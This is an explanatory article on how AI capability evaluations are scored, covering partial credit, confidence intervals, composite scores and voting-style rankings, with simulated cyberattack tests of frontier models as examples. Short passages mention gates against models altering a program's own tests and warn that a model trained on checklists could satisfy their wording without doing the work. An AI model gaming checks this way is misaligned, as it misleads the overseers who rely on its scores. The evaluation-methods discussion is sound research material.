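# Scoring AI capability evaluations: scorecards, single numbers and danger thresholds

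## What a suite of capability evaluations measures

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent testers evaluate new models partly to learn whether they could help someone break into computer networks, build a biological weapon or do other serious harm. They rarely run just one evaluation, and a typical one has the model attempt many tasks several times each, so the evaluator ends up with hundreds of results. The people who receive those results are often not technicians. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Someone deciding whether to release, buy or restrict a model usually wants to know whether it is dangerous. No single result answers that question,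 so someone has to derive an answer from the results, and the method they use can change the answer a good deal.

### From one run to a suite

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of an Anthropic model. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. This is a task, meaning a problem set to a model with a rule for scoring the result. Each attempt at a task is a run. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten runs, so its success rate, the share of runs that met the rule for success, was 30%.

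Some evaluators use different terms. In its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a task a "test item" and a run a "trial". Many people also use the term "benchmark" for a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them.

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a harness, which is the software, tools and limits through which it attempts a task. The harness passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, and stops the run when the model reaches its token limit. AISI set this limit at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The same model may well do worse in a poorer harness, so a success rate measures the model and harness together. *MMTB* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on multimedia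 files, defines the tested agent as one harness paired with one model.

Before measuring, evaluators also try to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They reword instructions, improve the tools, or let the model reason for longer. If they do too little of this, the test understates what the model can do. If they adjust the prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, the prompts can end up working only on those tasks, and the score can be too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises testers to tune on one set of tasks and report results from another. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected a larger budget to improve the results. The 30% is the result at that budget and probably understates what the model could do with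 a larger one.

Ten runs are also not many. A confidence interval expresses how far chance alone could have moved the result. Evaluators compute a 95% interval by a method that, over many repetitions of the experiment, would capture the true rate about 95% of the time. For a success rate p from n runs, one common version (Wilson's) runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

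For three successes in ten runs, this gives roughly 11% to 60%. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The interval for six in ten runs from about 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier interval, so the increase from three to six could be luck. The better evidence of improvement came from a second simulated network, which the newer checkpoint completed in three of ten attempts and the earlier one had never completed.

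The interval accounts only for chance, not for a badly built task, weak elicitation, or differences between a simulated network and a real one.

A suite is a collection of tasks or benchmarks that evaluators report together. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) add in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that the collection should serve a specific decision about risk. Besides the simulated networks, AISI's cyber tests included capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks. This figure averages over tasks as well as runs, so a model that always solves 73 tasks in a hundred and never solves the rest gets the same score as a model that solves every task 73% of the time. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty too, since different tasks of the same kind might have produced a different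 figure. NIST applied mixed models, a statistical method that can separate several sources of variation, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases the method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### What one result can carry

Across AISI's ten runs, Mythos Preview finished the attack 30% of the time and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never finished the attack. Mythos Preview's lead is 30% to zero by success rate, but it looks much smaller by average share of steps completed, at 69% to 50%. Both comparisons are accurate, but the second counts every step equally, and rules for partial credit can weight steps differently.

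A model's score on a task depends on the number of attempts and the rule for combining their results. A model that succeeds in three of ten runs scores 30% if the score is the mean, passes if one success is enough, and fails if it must succeed in most runs. The International Network's guide warns that such a choice changes what testers are measuring, and recommends that they report the rule along with the score.

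The next measure is cost. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which deals with models that operate a computer, recommends reporting both the dollar cost per attempt and the dollar cost per verified success. If a run costs $100 and three runs in ten succeed, each success costs about $333. Dollars are a better unit than tokens because token counts are not comparable across models or providers.

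A more recent AISI test shows how much cost and time can add. In December 2026, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that two models from OpenAI had taken over its hardest simulated network. As Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. On success rate the two models are level. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), however, the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. Once two models reach the top of the scale, the success rate can no longer tell them apart, and cost and time are where the difference shows. (Twelve out of twelve, incidentally, does not establish that the model never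 fails. Wilson's interval still reaches down to about 76%.)

A scorecard should list time separately from cost because some opportunities expire. A link with a countdown may expire before a slow model clicks on it, even if the model is cheap to run.

Human help is easier to overlook. In both AISI tests, evaluators set the goal and the model then worked alone, but a person might instead steer the model past an obstacle, or do most of the work and ask the model for help with the hardest part. AISI noted that a human operator could improve the Zero Energy results, but Help Net Security points out that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

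Finally, a success rate means little unless we know how difficult the task is. A convenient measure of difficulty is how long the task takes people. AISI, for example, estimated that people would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. But this measure can mislead. Gekker and colleagues give the example of cryptography puzzles that require a computer to try many keys. The first team to solve one may take hours, nearly all spent waiting for the computer.

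An evaluation's score is non-binary if it can take values between failure and full success, such as 22 steps completed out of 32. A report is multi-parameter if it gives more than one quantity, such as success rate and cost. Either property can occur without the other. A list of passes and failures with the price of each is multi-parameter, but its scores are binary. A report that gives only the average number of steps completed has a non-binary score and a single parameter.

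Researchers have been asking for fuller reports for some time. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) says a single success metric is insufficient for systems that act over many steps. Yet most public leaderboards for such systems still rank them by one score, according to another survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). One harness can then rank above another simply by retrying more often and spending more, without the ranking showing that this is the reason.

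### Capability, comparison and risk

Even a full set of parameters is not enough to determine whether a model is dangerous. A headline such as "AI model cracks hardest cyber test" conflates what the model can do, how it compares with other models, and how much risk it adds.

The first question is about capability, and an honest answer must state the test conditions, because they determine what the result shows. Zero Energy is evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a small simulated network with strong security controls. The model did so with its cyber safeguards switched off and no security team watching. Because of a setup error, it also started further inside the network than AISI had intended. The result is still not trivial, since AISI had planted no route for the model to find.

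Comparing models requires less of a test, because its faults do limited damage as long as they affect every model alike. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed Zero Energy in every attempt, which is informative even to a reader who doubts that the simulation resembles a real company. Treating the models differently distorts a comparison much more, so a fair one needs similar harnesses, budgets and care in elicitation, as well as error bars. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares one model's success rate at developing software exploits with those of other models and gives a 95% confidence interval for each.

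Developers sometimes draw conclusions about risk solely by comparing models' scores. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says a new model may be considered safe enough to release if it scores consistently below an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. This reasoning is sensible, but the comparison doesn't measure risk, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the developer's judgment of the older model.

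To assess risk directly, an evaluator needs a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, with what resources and in how many attempts. Gekker and colleagues offer two from cybersecurity. In one, AI helps experts build weapons that previously only states could build. In the other, developers with no security background use it to produce automated attack tools. An AI model might greatly increase the second risk and hardly affect the first.

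In cases like these, the model contributes to the harm through uplift, the increase in a person's or group's chance of success from access to a model. Researchers measure uplift by giving the same task to two groups, one with the model and one without. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a task with ordinary internet access and 25% complete it with the model's help. The uplift is 15 percentage points. This calculation doesn't use the model's own success rate, which may not track uplift closely. For example, a model that performs very well alone gives little uplift to an expert who would have succeeded without it.

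Estimating risk takes more than measuring uplift. The Frontier Model Forum says that it also requires knowing, among other things, how many people might attempt the harm, how likely they are to try, and how often they would succeed outside the laboratory. It adds that there is no agreed method for turning the results of even the most realistic simulation into a figure for real-world risk. Evaluators must also decide which risk they mean. Gekker and colleagues distinguish three kinds: absolute risk, which comes directly from the system; marginal risk, which the system adds to that from technology and information already available; and residual risk, which assumes that nobody gets round the safeguards. A test with the safeguards switched off, like Zero Energy, cannot measure residual risk.

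Interpreting the Zero Energy results takes a lot of judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He based this on the security practices his agency commonly finds in such networks, which the test scores do not measure.

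Because such judgement is slow and open to dispute, developers and regulators try to do some of it in advance. They set a capability threshold, the level of a capability at which they require a response, such as stronger safeguards or a delay in release. Gekker and colleagues give a specific example, the ability to write code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time. They want experts to argue about the level while designing the test, not after the results are in.

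### Three choices between the results and the answer

An evaluator with hundreds of results has three choices to make. One is how to score each task. The evaluator can report Mythos Preview's ten runs at The Last Ones as 30%, 69% or "solved", depending on the scoring rule.

The evaluator must also decide how to combine the task scores, either into a single number, called a composite index, or side by side in a scorecard. Averaging the model's 73% on expert capture-the-flag tasks with its 30% on the simulated network gives about 52%, which is not its success rate on either. A scorecard avoids that problem, but the reader must then decide how much weight to give each score and may be less equipped to do so than the evaluator.

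The remaining choice is what to compare the result with. A 30% success rate on The Last Ones was a breakthrough compared with earlier models, none of which had finished it, but it is poor compared with a professional who could reliably finish it in about 20 hours. Whether it crosses a capability threshold depends on the threat model, which determines what success rate counts as dangerous. An attacker who can try a hundred networks and needs to breach only one has little reason to mind failing seven times in ten.

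## Scoring a single task: pass, fail and partial credit

Short tasks are easy to score because the model either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't. Long tasks are harder to score because a run can go well for hours and then fail on a single detail. Evaluators disagree about how to score such a run, and they choose between four kinds of rule, which differ in how much credit an unfinished task gets.

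### Four rules and one flawed chart

The strictest rule is all-or-nothing scoring. A run that meets every requirement scores 1, and every other run scores 0.

With checkpoints, the evaluator lists intermediate results in advance and gives credit for each one the model reaches. For example, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 out of 32 steps on The Last Ones. With weighted criteria, the evaluator assigns each requirement a share of the total score based on its importance, then adds up the shares for the requirements the run meets.

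With checkpoints or weights, a run can fail at something essential and make up for it elsewhere. Some evaluators prevent this by marking certain criteria as critical. If a run fails a critical criterion, they cap its score below full marks or set it to zero (gating).

Suppose a model has to add a sales chart to a slide deck. Three criteria are critical: the chart is on the right slide, has the right title and shows the right figures. Four more are non-critical: the other slides are unchanged, the existing text is intact, nothing overlaps, and the fonts match. The model produces a neat chart with the wrong figures, so it meets two of the three critical criteria and all four non-critical ones. All-or-nothing scoring gives this run 0. The plain mean gives it 6/7, or 0.86, even though the wrong figures make the chart unusable.

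*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, gives a run 0 if it fails any critical criterion. Otherwise, the run's score is the mean of its scores on the non-critical criteria.

Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, found that this rule often failed to reward partial progress on their own benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks. They replaced it with

score = max{0, C − 0.3(1 − N)},

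where C is the mean score on the critical criteria and N the mean on the non-critical ones. For the chart, C is 2/3 and N is 1, so the score is 0.67. Failures on non-critical criteria can subtract at most 0.3, and successes on them add nothing of their own.

That last property keeps a model from earning credit for doing nothing. A model that never touches the file still meets all four non-critical criteria, such as leaving the other slides unchanged and keeping the text intact. The plain mean gives it 4/7, or 0.57, but the formula gives it 0.

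The table adds a third run, in which the model gets the chart right but does the layout badly and meets only two of the four non-critical criteria.

| Rule | Neat chart, wrong figures | Right chart, messy layout | Untouched file |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain mean | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Plain mean, capped at 0.60 if a critical criterion fails | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gate, then average | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
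| Critical mean minus penalty | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0 |

The plain mean ranks the wrong chart above the right one. Every rule that treats critical criteria separately ranks the right chart higher, though by very different margins. The cap doesn't lower the untouched file's score, which is already below the cap.

One way to check a scoring rule is to compare it with people's judgement, as Gandhi and colleagues did. Annotators produced two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, ranging from no progress to a perfect result, and the team compared each attempt's score with the level it was meant to represent. The rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is decent evidence for the scoring scheme as a whole, but it does not test the number 0.3, which remains a judgement about how much untidiness should lower a score.

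### What the rule does to the results

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these rules. Each of seven models attempted each of 100 programming tasks five times. Each task is a change request for a large existing program, and the engineer who wrote the task also wrote its grader, typically with about ten weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must pass to be acceptable. If a run fails a blocker, its score is capped, for example at 0.60. Fourteen tasks also have gates, such as a rule that the model must not alter the program's own tests. A run that fails a gate scores 0.

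Four of the seven models (Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and Gemini 3.8 Flash) earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, but scored between 32.2% and 40.0% with partial credit. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, earned full credit in 26.6% of runs and scored 67.3% with partial credit. Full-credit rates were low partly because the team selected the tasks to be difficult for current models.

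Vrdoljak and colleagues defend partial credit by pointing out that pass-or-fail grading would have put the four weaker models' scores in a narrow range. Partial credit widened that range, but it put only Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead, and the differences among the other three were within the margin of error. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned full credit three times as often as Qwen 3.8 Max but scored a point lower with partial credit.

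Blockers reduced the score of 7.8% of all runs, and gates set the score of another 2.3% to zero. The strongest models lost the most because their scores were higher to begin with. The ranking would have been the same without these rules, so someone who only wants a ranking could leave them out, but they can greatly affect scores on individual tasks. In one task about cancelling queued jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. The team gives this as its clearest case of gates catching behaviour that ordinary tests would have rewarded.

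The team also made sure that doing nothing earned no credit. Before accepting a task, it ran the grader on the untouched program, which had to score 0, and on the task author's solution, which had to score exactly 1.

A bigger source of confusion is that many benchmarks publish an all-or-nothing score and a partial score side by side, both as percentages. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 long tasks on a desktop computer, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The grader inspects only the final state of the computer, so the model can take any route. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives the formulas for the two scores. If the tasks have scores s₁ to s_N between 0 and 1, then

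Partial = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with a score of exactly 1) / N.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on the partial measure and 20.6% on the binary one, so it completed about a fifth of the tasks. Its 54.8% is not comparable with another model's binary score. A completed task adds the same amount to both measures, so the difference between them is the partial credit for unfinished tasks. Opus 4.8 therefore earned about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it didn't complete. The same calculation gives about 42% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 49.5% and 13.0%. The two models did almost equally well on unfinished tasks, and Opus 4.8 led on the partial measure mainly because it completed more tasks.

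The choice of measure can also change how models rank. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial score (49.5% to 48.9%) but well behind on completed tasks (13.0% to 18.2%). *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% binary and 53.3% partial for its largest model, which puts it above Opus 4.8 on one measure and below it on the other. This particular result matters little, because a lead of 0.6 points is less than one task in 108, but the developers of either model could still truthfully claim first place.

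*RSIAgent* reports scores on only the 82 of the 108 tasks that work offline, so even its binary scores are not comparable with the ones above.

Partial credit tends to make a weaker performer look closer to a stronger one. On the PowerPoint tasks, Gandhi and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Opus completed 45% and human participants 80%, so the model's success rate was 56% of the human rate. With partial credit, the model's average score was 0.57 and the humans' was 0.90, which put the model at 63% of the human level.

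### The case for partial credit

The best reason to give partial credit is that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't measure a model's progress on tasks it fails to finish. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* with DeepRed, a benchmark of ten capture-the-flag challenges. In their preliminary tests, no model obtained the final flag in any challenge, so all-or-nothing scoring would have given every model a zero.

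The team instead divided each challenge into checkpoints, using other people's published solutions. Ten models each completed, on average, between 5% and 35% of the checkpoints. The team excluded expensive models, so these were not the strongest of their time, but their scores show differences that all-zero scores would have hidden.

Checkpoints can introduce scoring errors. A published solution may skip steps or describe only one of several routes, and a model that takes another route then loses credit it deserves. According to the DeepRed paper, each of its challenges has a single route. Deciding which checkpoints a run reached also takes interpretation, which checking for a captured flag does not. DeepRed used one language model to summarise the record of a run and another to decide which checkpoints the run had reached. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human markers and 0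 is what chance would produce, the best pair of models reached 0.72. With one of the summarising models, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the judging.

Partial credit can also reveal differences between two failed runs. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, studied whether models do better with a "skill", a package of written instructions for a type of task. They scored each run by the share of the task's checklist items it satisfied, excluding items that could not be judged from the record of the run. In 879 pairs of runs, the model failed both with the skill and without it, so all-or-nothing scoring shows no effect. The checklist score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%.

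Some of this is probably luck. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that when one model repeats one task, its scores have a typical spread (standard deviation) of 7 to 17 points, depending on the model. We should therefore expect changes of 0.10 between two single runs even if the skill does nothing, and luck would produce about as many gains as losses. The checklist is more useful for finding which requirement a particular run missed.

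For safety, partial credit is most important as an early warning. On AISI's simulated network, a table of completions would have shown only zeros until Mythos Preview's first full takeover, but the average number of steps completed had already reached 16 with Claude Opus 4.6.

But the average gives a poor picture of what changed next. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps includes the three runs that reached the end, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6. The new model differed more in sometimes reaching the end than in usually getting further.

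A model's best run shows that it can finish a task, but not how often it does. In a chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber tie at step 32 in their best attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 in the institute's tests.

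A step count also doesn't measure how close a model is to success. A model that has passed half the checkpoints may still be far from finishing, because the remaining ones may be much harder. Al-Kaswan and colleagues allowed each run up to 60 actions and found that models made most of their progress in the first 20 and tended to get lost after that.

### When half a task is worth something

The main objection to partial credit is that a partly completed task may have no practical value. For example, an employee who fills in most of an expense claim correctly but enters the wrong amount will not be reimbursed correctly. In *OSWorld 2.0*, no model in the comparison completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes, even though partial scores stayed high. Someone who delegated one of those tasks would have had to find and fix the error, which might take longer than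 doing the work from scratch.

Failed runs can also rate highly. In one case from Qin and colleagues, the record of a run supported all nine items on the checklist, but the benchmark's official test rejected the file that the model had saved. When the team counted the official test as a tenth item, the failed run still scored 0.900. Human annotators who saw only the records rated the progress of failed runs at 7.88 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.86 for successful runs.

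Qin and colleagues publish ahelper score called Perfect to stop a high score from hiding a fatal mistake. It is 1 if the judge finds no violated item on the checklist and 0 otherwise. This is a sensible addition because it shows readers whether a score of 0.9 includes a violation. But Perfect can't replace the official test, because it leaves out the official result. The run with the rejected file, for example, gets a 1. Over 4,455 runs, Perfect agreed with the official result only 66.4% of the time.

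The team also warns against training models on such checklists. A model could learn to produce records that satisfy the wording of each item without doing the work, and partial credit would reward it for every item it satisfied this way.

*Mind2Web 2* allows partial credit only for incremental progress that has "genuine utility" for the user. If someone asks for five pieces of furniture and the model finds three that meet all the requirements, the run gets credit for those three because the user can use them. A piece that meets only some of its requirements gets no credit, because it is still unsuitable.

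The rule works well for a shopping list, where it is clear who the user is. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the user is a hypothetical attacker, and what counts as useful depends on who that attacker is and what they want. If a model always stops at step 22, an attacker who needs control of the whole network gains little, but one who only wants the customer records may already have them. A novice may be stuck where the model stops, while an expert could take over and finish the job. Usefulness also depends on whether the network is defended. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. In a defended network, an attack that stalls halfway could alert the security team and leave the attacker worse off than before.

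An evaluator can apply the *Mind2Web 2* rule to dangerous tasks by placing checkpoints where a particular attacker could stop with something useful. A score built from those checkpoints gives some indication of present danger. It will miss some of the progress that matters for early warning, since a step that is useless to any attacker today may still indicate that the next model will complete the task. The full step count is better for early warning, provided that the number of completed runs is reported with it.

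## Averaging and ranking across tasks

Evaluators usually combine a model's scores on different tasks by averaging them. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) compares this practice with utilitarianism, which judges a society by adding up the welfare of its members. Leaderboard designers add up a model's scores in much the same way, usually without giving an argument for doing so.

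The general form is the weighted mean. If a model has scores s₁ to sₙ, and the evaluator gives them positive weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the composite is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

An ordinary average gives every score the weight 1/n.

### What an average takes for granted

Averaging makes sense only if a point on each benchmark is worth the same. On OSWorld 2.0, for example, GPT-5.5 was 0.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with partial credit but 5.2 points behind when only completed tasks counted. If an evaluator averages this benchmark with a second one on which GPT-5.5 leads by 3 points, GPT-5.5 comes out 1.8 points ahead overall with partial credit but 1.1 points behind without it.

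Scores are harder to combine when they are in different units. Success rates are percentages and costs are in dollars, so someone has to decide how many dollars a percentage point is worth. Rofin and colleagues mention one scheme, Dynascore, that borrows such a conversion rate from economics. A common alternative is to standardise each score by subtracting the average score of all models on that benchmark and dividing by the standard deviation. This gives every benchmark the same spread, but it makes a model's standardised score depend on which other models are included.

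An average also lets strength in one task make up for weakness in another. A model that scored 52% on both the capture-the-flag tasks and the simulated network would have about the same average as Mythos Preview. Someone choosing a general assistant may not mind the difference, but an attacker who needs only the skills that capture-the-flag tasks test would much prefer Mythos Preview, which scored far higher on those tasks. Rules that forbid this kind of compensation need separate scores, so they belong with scorecards.

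Equal weights need a justification too, because an area with more benchmarks counts for more in the average. Suppose a suite contains four cyber benchmarks and one biology benchmark. In a plain average, cyber makes up 80% of the composite. A 20-point gain on every cyber benchmark raises the composite by 16 points, compared with 4 points for the same gain in biology. Cyber may have this much weight only because its tasks were easier to write, not because anyone decided it matters four times as much.

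Rofin and colleagues offer a simple correction, which is to group similar tasks and divide each task's weight by the size of its group. The four cyber benchmarks then get 1/8 each and biology gets 1/2. But the evaluator still has to decide which tasks are similar, and benchmark names are a poor guide.

### Six scores, fewer than two dimensions

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined data on 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking by the AI company Hugging Face. The leaderboard reports six benchmarks, two on reasoning and one each on instruction following, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

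Their measure, effective dimensionality (ED), estimates how many independent ways the models differ in. Imagine each model as a point with one coordinate per benchmark. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the shares of the total variance along these directions, then

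ED = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

ED is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 6 if six directions share it equally. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, ED is 1/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5, because the second direction accounts for much less of the variance than the first.

For the six scores on the leaderboard, ED is about 1.7. The first direction accounts for 76% of the variance, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Two of the benchmarks, BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge), rank the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so an equal-weight average effectively counts that order twice.

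A duplicate benchmark can affect rankings. Removing MMLU-Pro changes ED by less than 0.02, but it shifts weight to the other benchmarks, so the overall leader drops to fourth place and 1,477 models move by more than 100 places.

Sha and Zhao then drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader under equal weights lost first place in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader changed in only 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal, but in 63% when they varied enough for one or two benchmarks to dominate. In mathematics, the equal-weights leader ranked 441st of 4,576 models, which is in the top tenth but well behind the best models for someone who needs one for mathematics.

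Category labels don't reveal this kind of overlap. MMLU-Pro sorts its questions into 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but the subject scores have an ED of only 1.1. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools correctly, has 20 categories and an ED of 1.5.

ED depends on which models took the benchmark as well as on the benchmark itself, so it should not be treated as a count of the abilities tested. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that two tasks may correlate because they test the same ability, or because current models that have one ability also tend to have the other. Training a model specifically on biology could break the second kind of correlation. A correlation of 0.96 is therefore a good reason to drop a benchmark from a ranking, but a weaker reason to drop it from a safety test, where exceptional models matter most.

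The strongest models on the leaderboard also differ from each other in more ways than the models just below them do. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by overall score and computed ED for groups of 500. ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 at the top. They suspect that developers of the best models train them in more varied ways. If so, a single number loses more information about the strongest models, which matter most to evaluators of dangerous capabilities, than about the models just below them.

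### The limit on any composite

When two benchmarks rank models very differently, no choice of weights gives a composite that represents both well. Sha and Zhao prove an exact limit on how well a composite can represent both, and the derivation takes a few lines.

Standardise the scores on both benchmarks, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Take the composite c = ws₁ + (1 − w)s₂, with w between 0 and 1. Its variance is

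V = w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ = 1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − ρ).

The composite's correlation with the first benchmark is (w + (1 − w)ρ)/√V, and its correlation with the second is ((1 − w) + wρ)/√V. These add up to (1 + ρ)/√V, so the smaller of them is at most half of that. This upper bound is highest when V is lowest, which happens at w = 1/2, where V = (1 + ρ)/2. With equal weights the two correlations are the same, so both reach the bound:

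√((1 + ρ)/2).

If scores on two benchmarks have correlation ρ, no positively weighted composite can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For BBH and MMLU-Pro, ρ is 0.96 and the limit is 0.99, so a composite of the two can keep almost all the information in either benchmark's scores.

Sha and Zhao's most striking case is a pair with ρ = −0.64, the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR. Here the limit is 0.42. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that one quantity accounts for in another, so even the best composite accounts for only about 18% of the variance on each benchmark. (The proof concerns correlations between scores and the −0.64 is a correlation between ranks, so the figure is exact for a composite of ranks and approximate for a composite of scores.)

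The −0.64 comes from a subset of 188 mostly well-known models. Across all 4,576 models the correlation is about +0.5, which gives a much higher limit of 0.87. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the difference to model size. Larger models tend to score higher on both benchmarks, and the full list contains models of many sizes. But among the subset's 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation is −0.68. A composite may therefore be adequate for deciding whether to move to a much larger model but misleading for choosing among models of similar size.

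### What a lead on average is worth

In *Position*, an argument about how researchers claim to have the best model, Oh (2026) asks what else a reader would assume about a model with the best average. Oh applies three tests to the leader in each pair of models. The leader should win on more than 60% of the tasks, its average lead should exceed 0.2 standard deviations of the task-by-task differences, and reversing the lead should require removing more than a fifth of the tasks.

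On ten public leaderboards, between 39% and 75% of the pairs among the top models failed at least one test. The lowest figure comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the highest from a benchmark of forecasting models. The forecasting result also depended on the unit of the score. When Oh measured the same models on the same data, 62% of pairs failed using average error, compared with 75% using squared error, which gives large mistakes much more influence.

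Many of these pairs are close rivals, and we should expect a narrow lead to be fragile. The figures therefore cast doubt on headlines about which of the top models is best. They don't show that averages are useless for separating good models from bad ones, and Oh doesn't claim they do.

A benchmark with more tasks would not necessarily settle the matter. Oh drew smaller sets of subjects from MMLU and found about the same failure rate with 7 subjects as with all 57. More tasks reduce the effect of luck, but if one model is better at law and another at chemistry, more questions of both kinds will confirm the difference.

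### Ranks instead of scores

An evaluator can avoid the problem of units by ranking the models and discarding their scores. Models can be ranked separately by success rate, cost and speed without deciding how many seconds a dollar is worth. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls a method ordinal if it uses only such rankings, and cardinal if, like the weighted mean, it also uses the size of the differences.

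*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Each task produces a ranking of the models, and combining these rankings into an overall order requires a voting rule.

Pairwise majority seems the fairest rule. Model A ranks above model B if it does better on more of the benchmarks. With three models and three benchmarks, this can already go wrong:

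| Place | Cyber | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Model A does better than B on cyber and persuasion, B does better than C on cyber and biology, and C does better than A on biology and persuasion. Each model loses to another on two of the three tasks, so there is no winner and no consistent order.

Real evaluations produce such cycles too. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on MMLU's formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and length of output. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. They found at least one cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

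The Borda count avoids cycles by giving points for each place. With three models, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. Suppose that three benchmarks rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If only A and B are on the leaderboard, first place earns 1 point, and A wins by 3 to 2. With C added, A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points and B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C comes last with 2 points. The order flips because C finishes between B and A on two benchmarks, which widens B's lead over A there.

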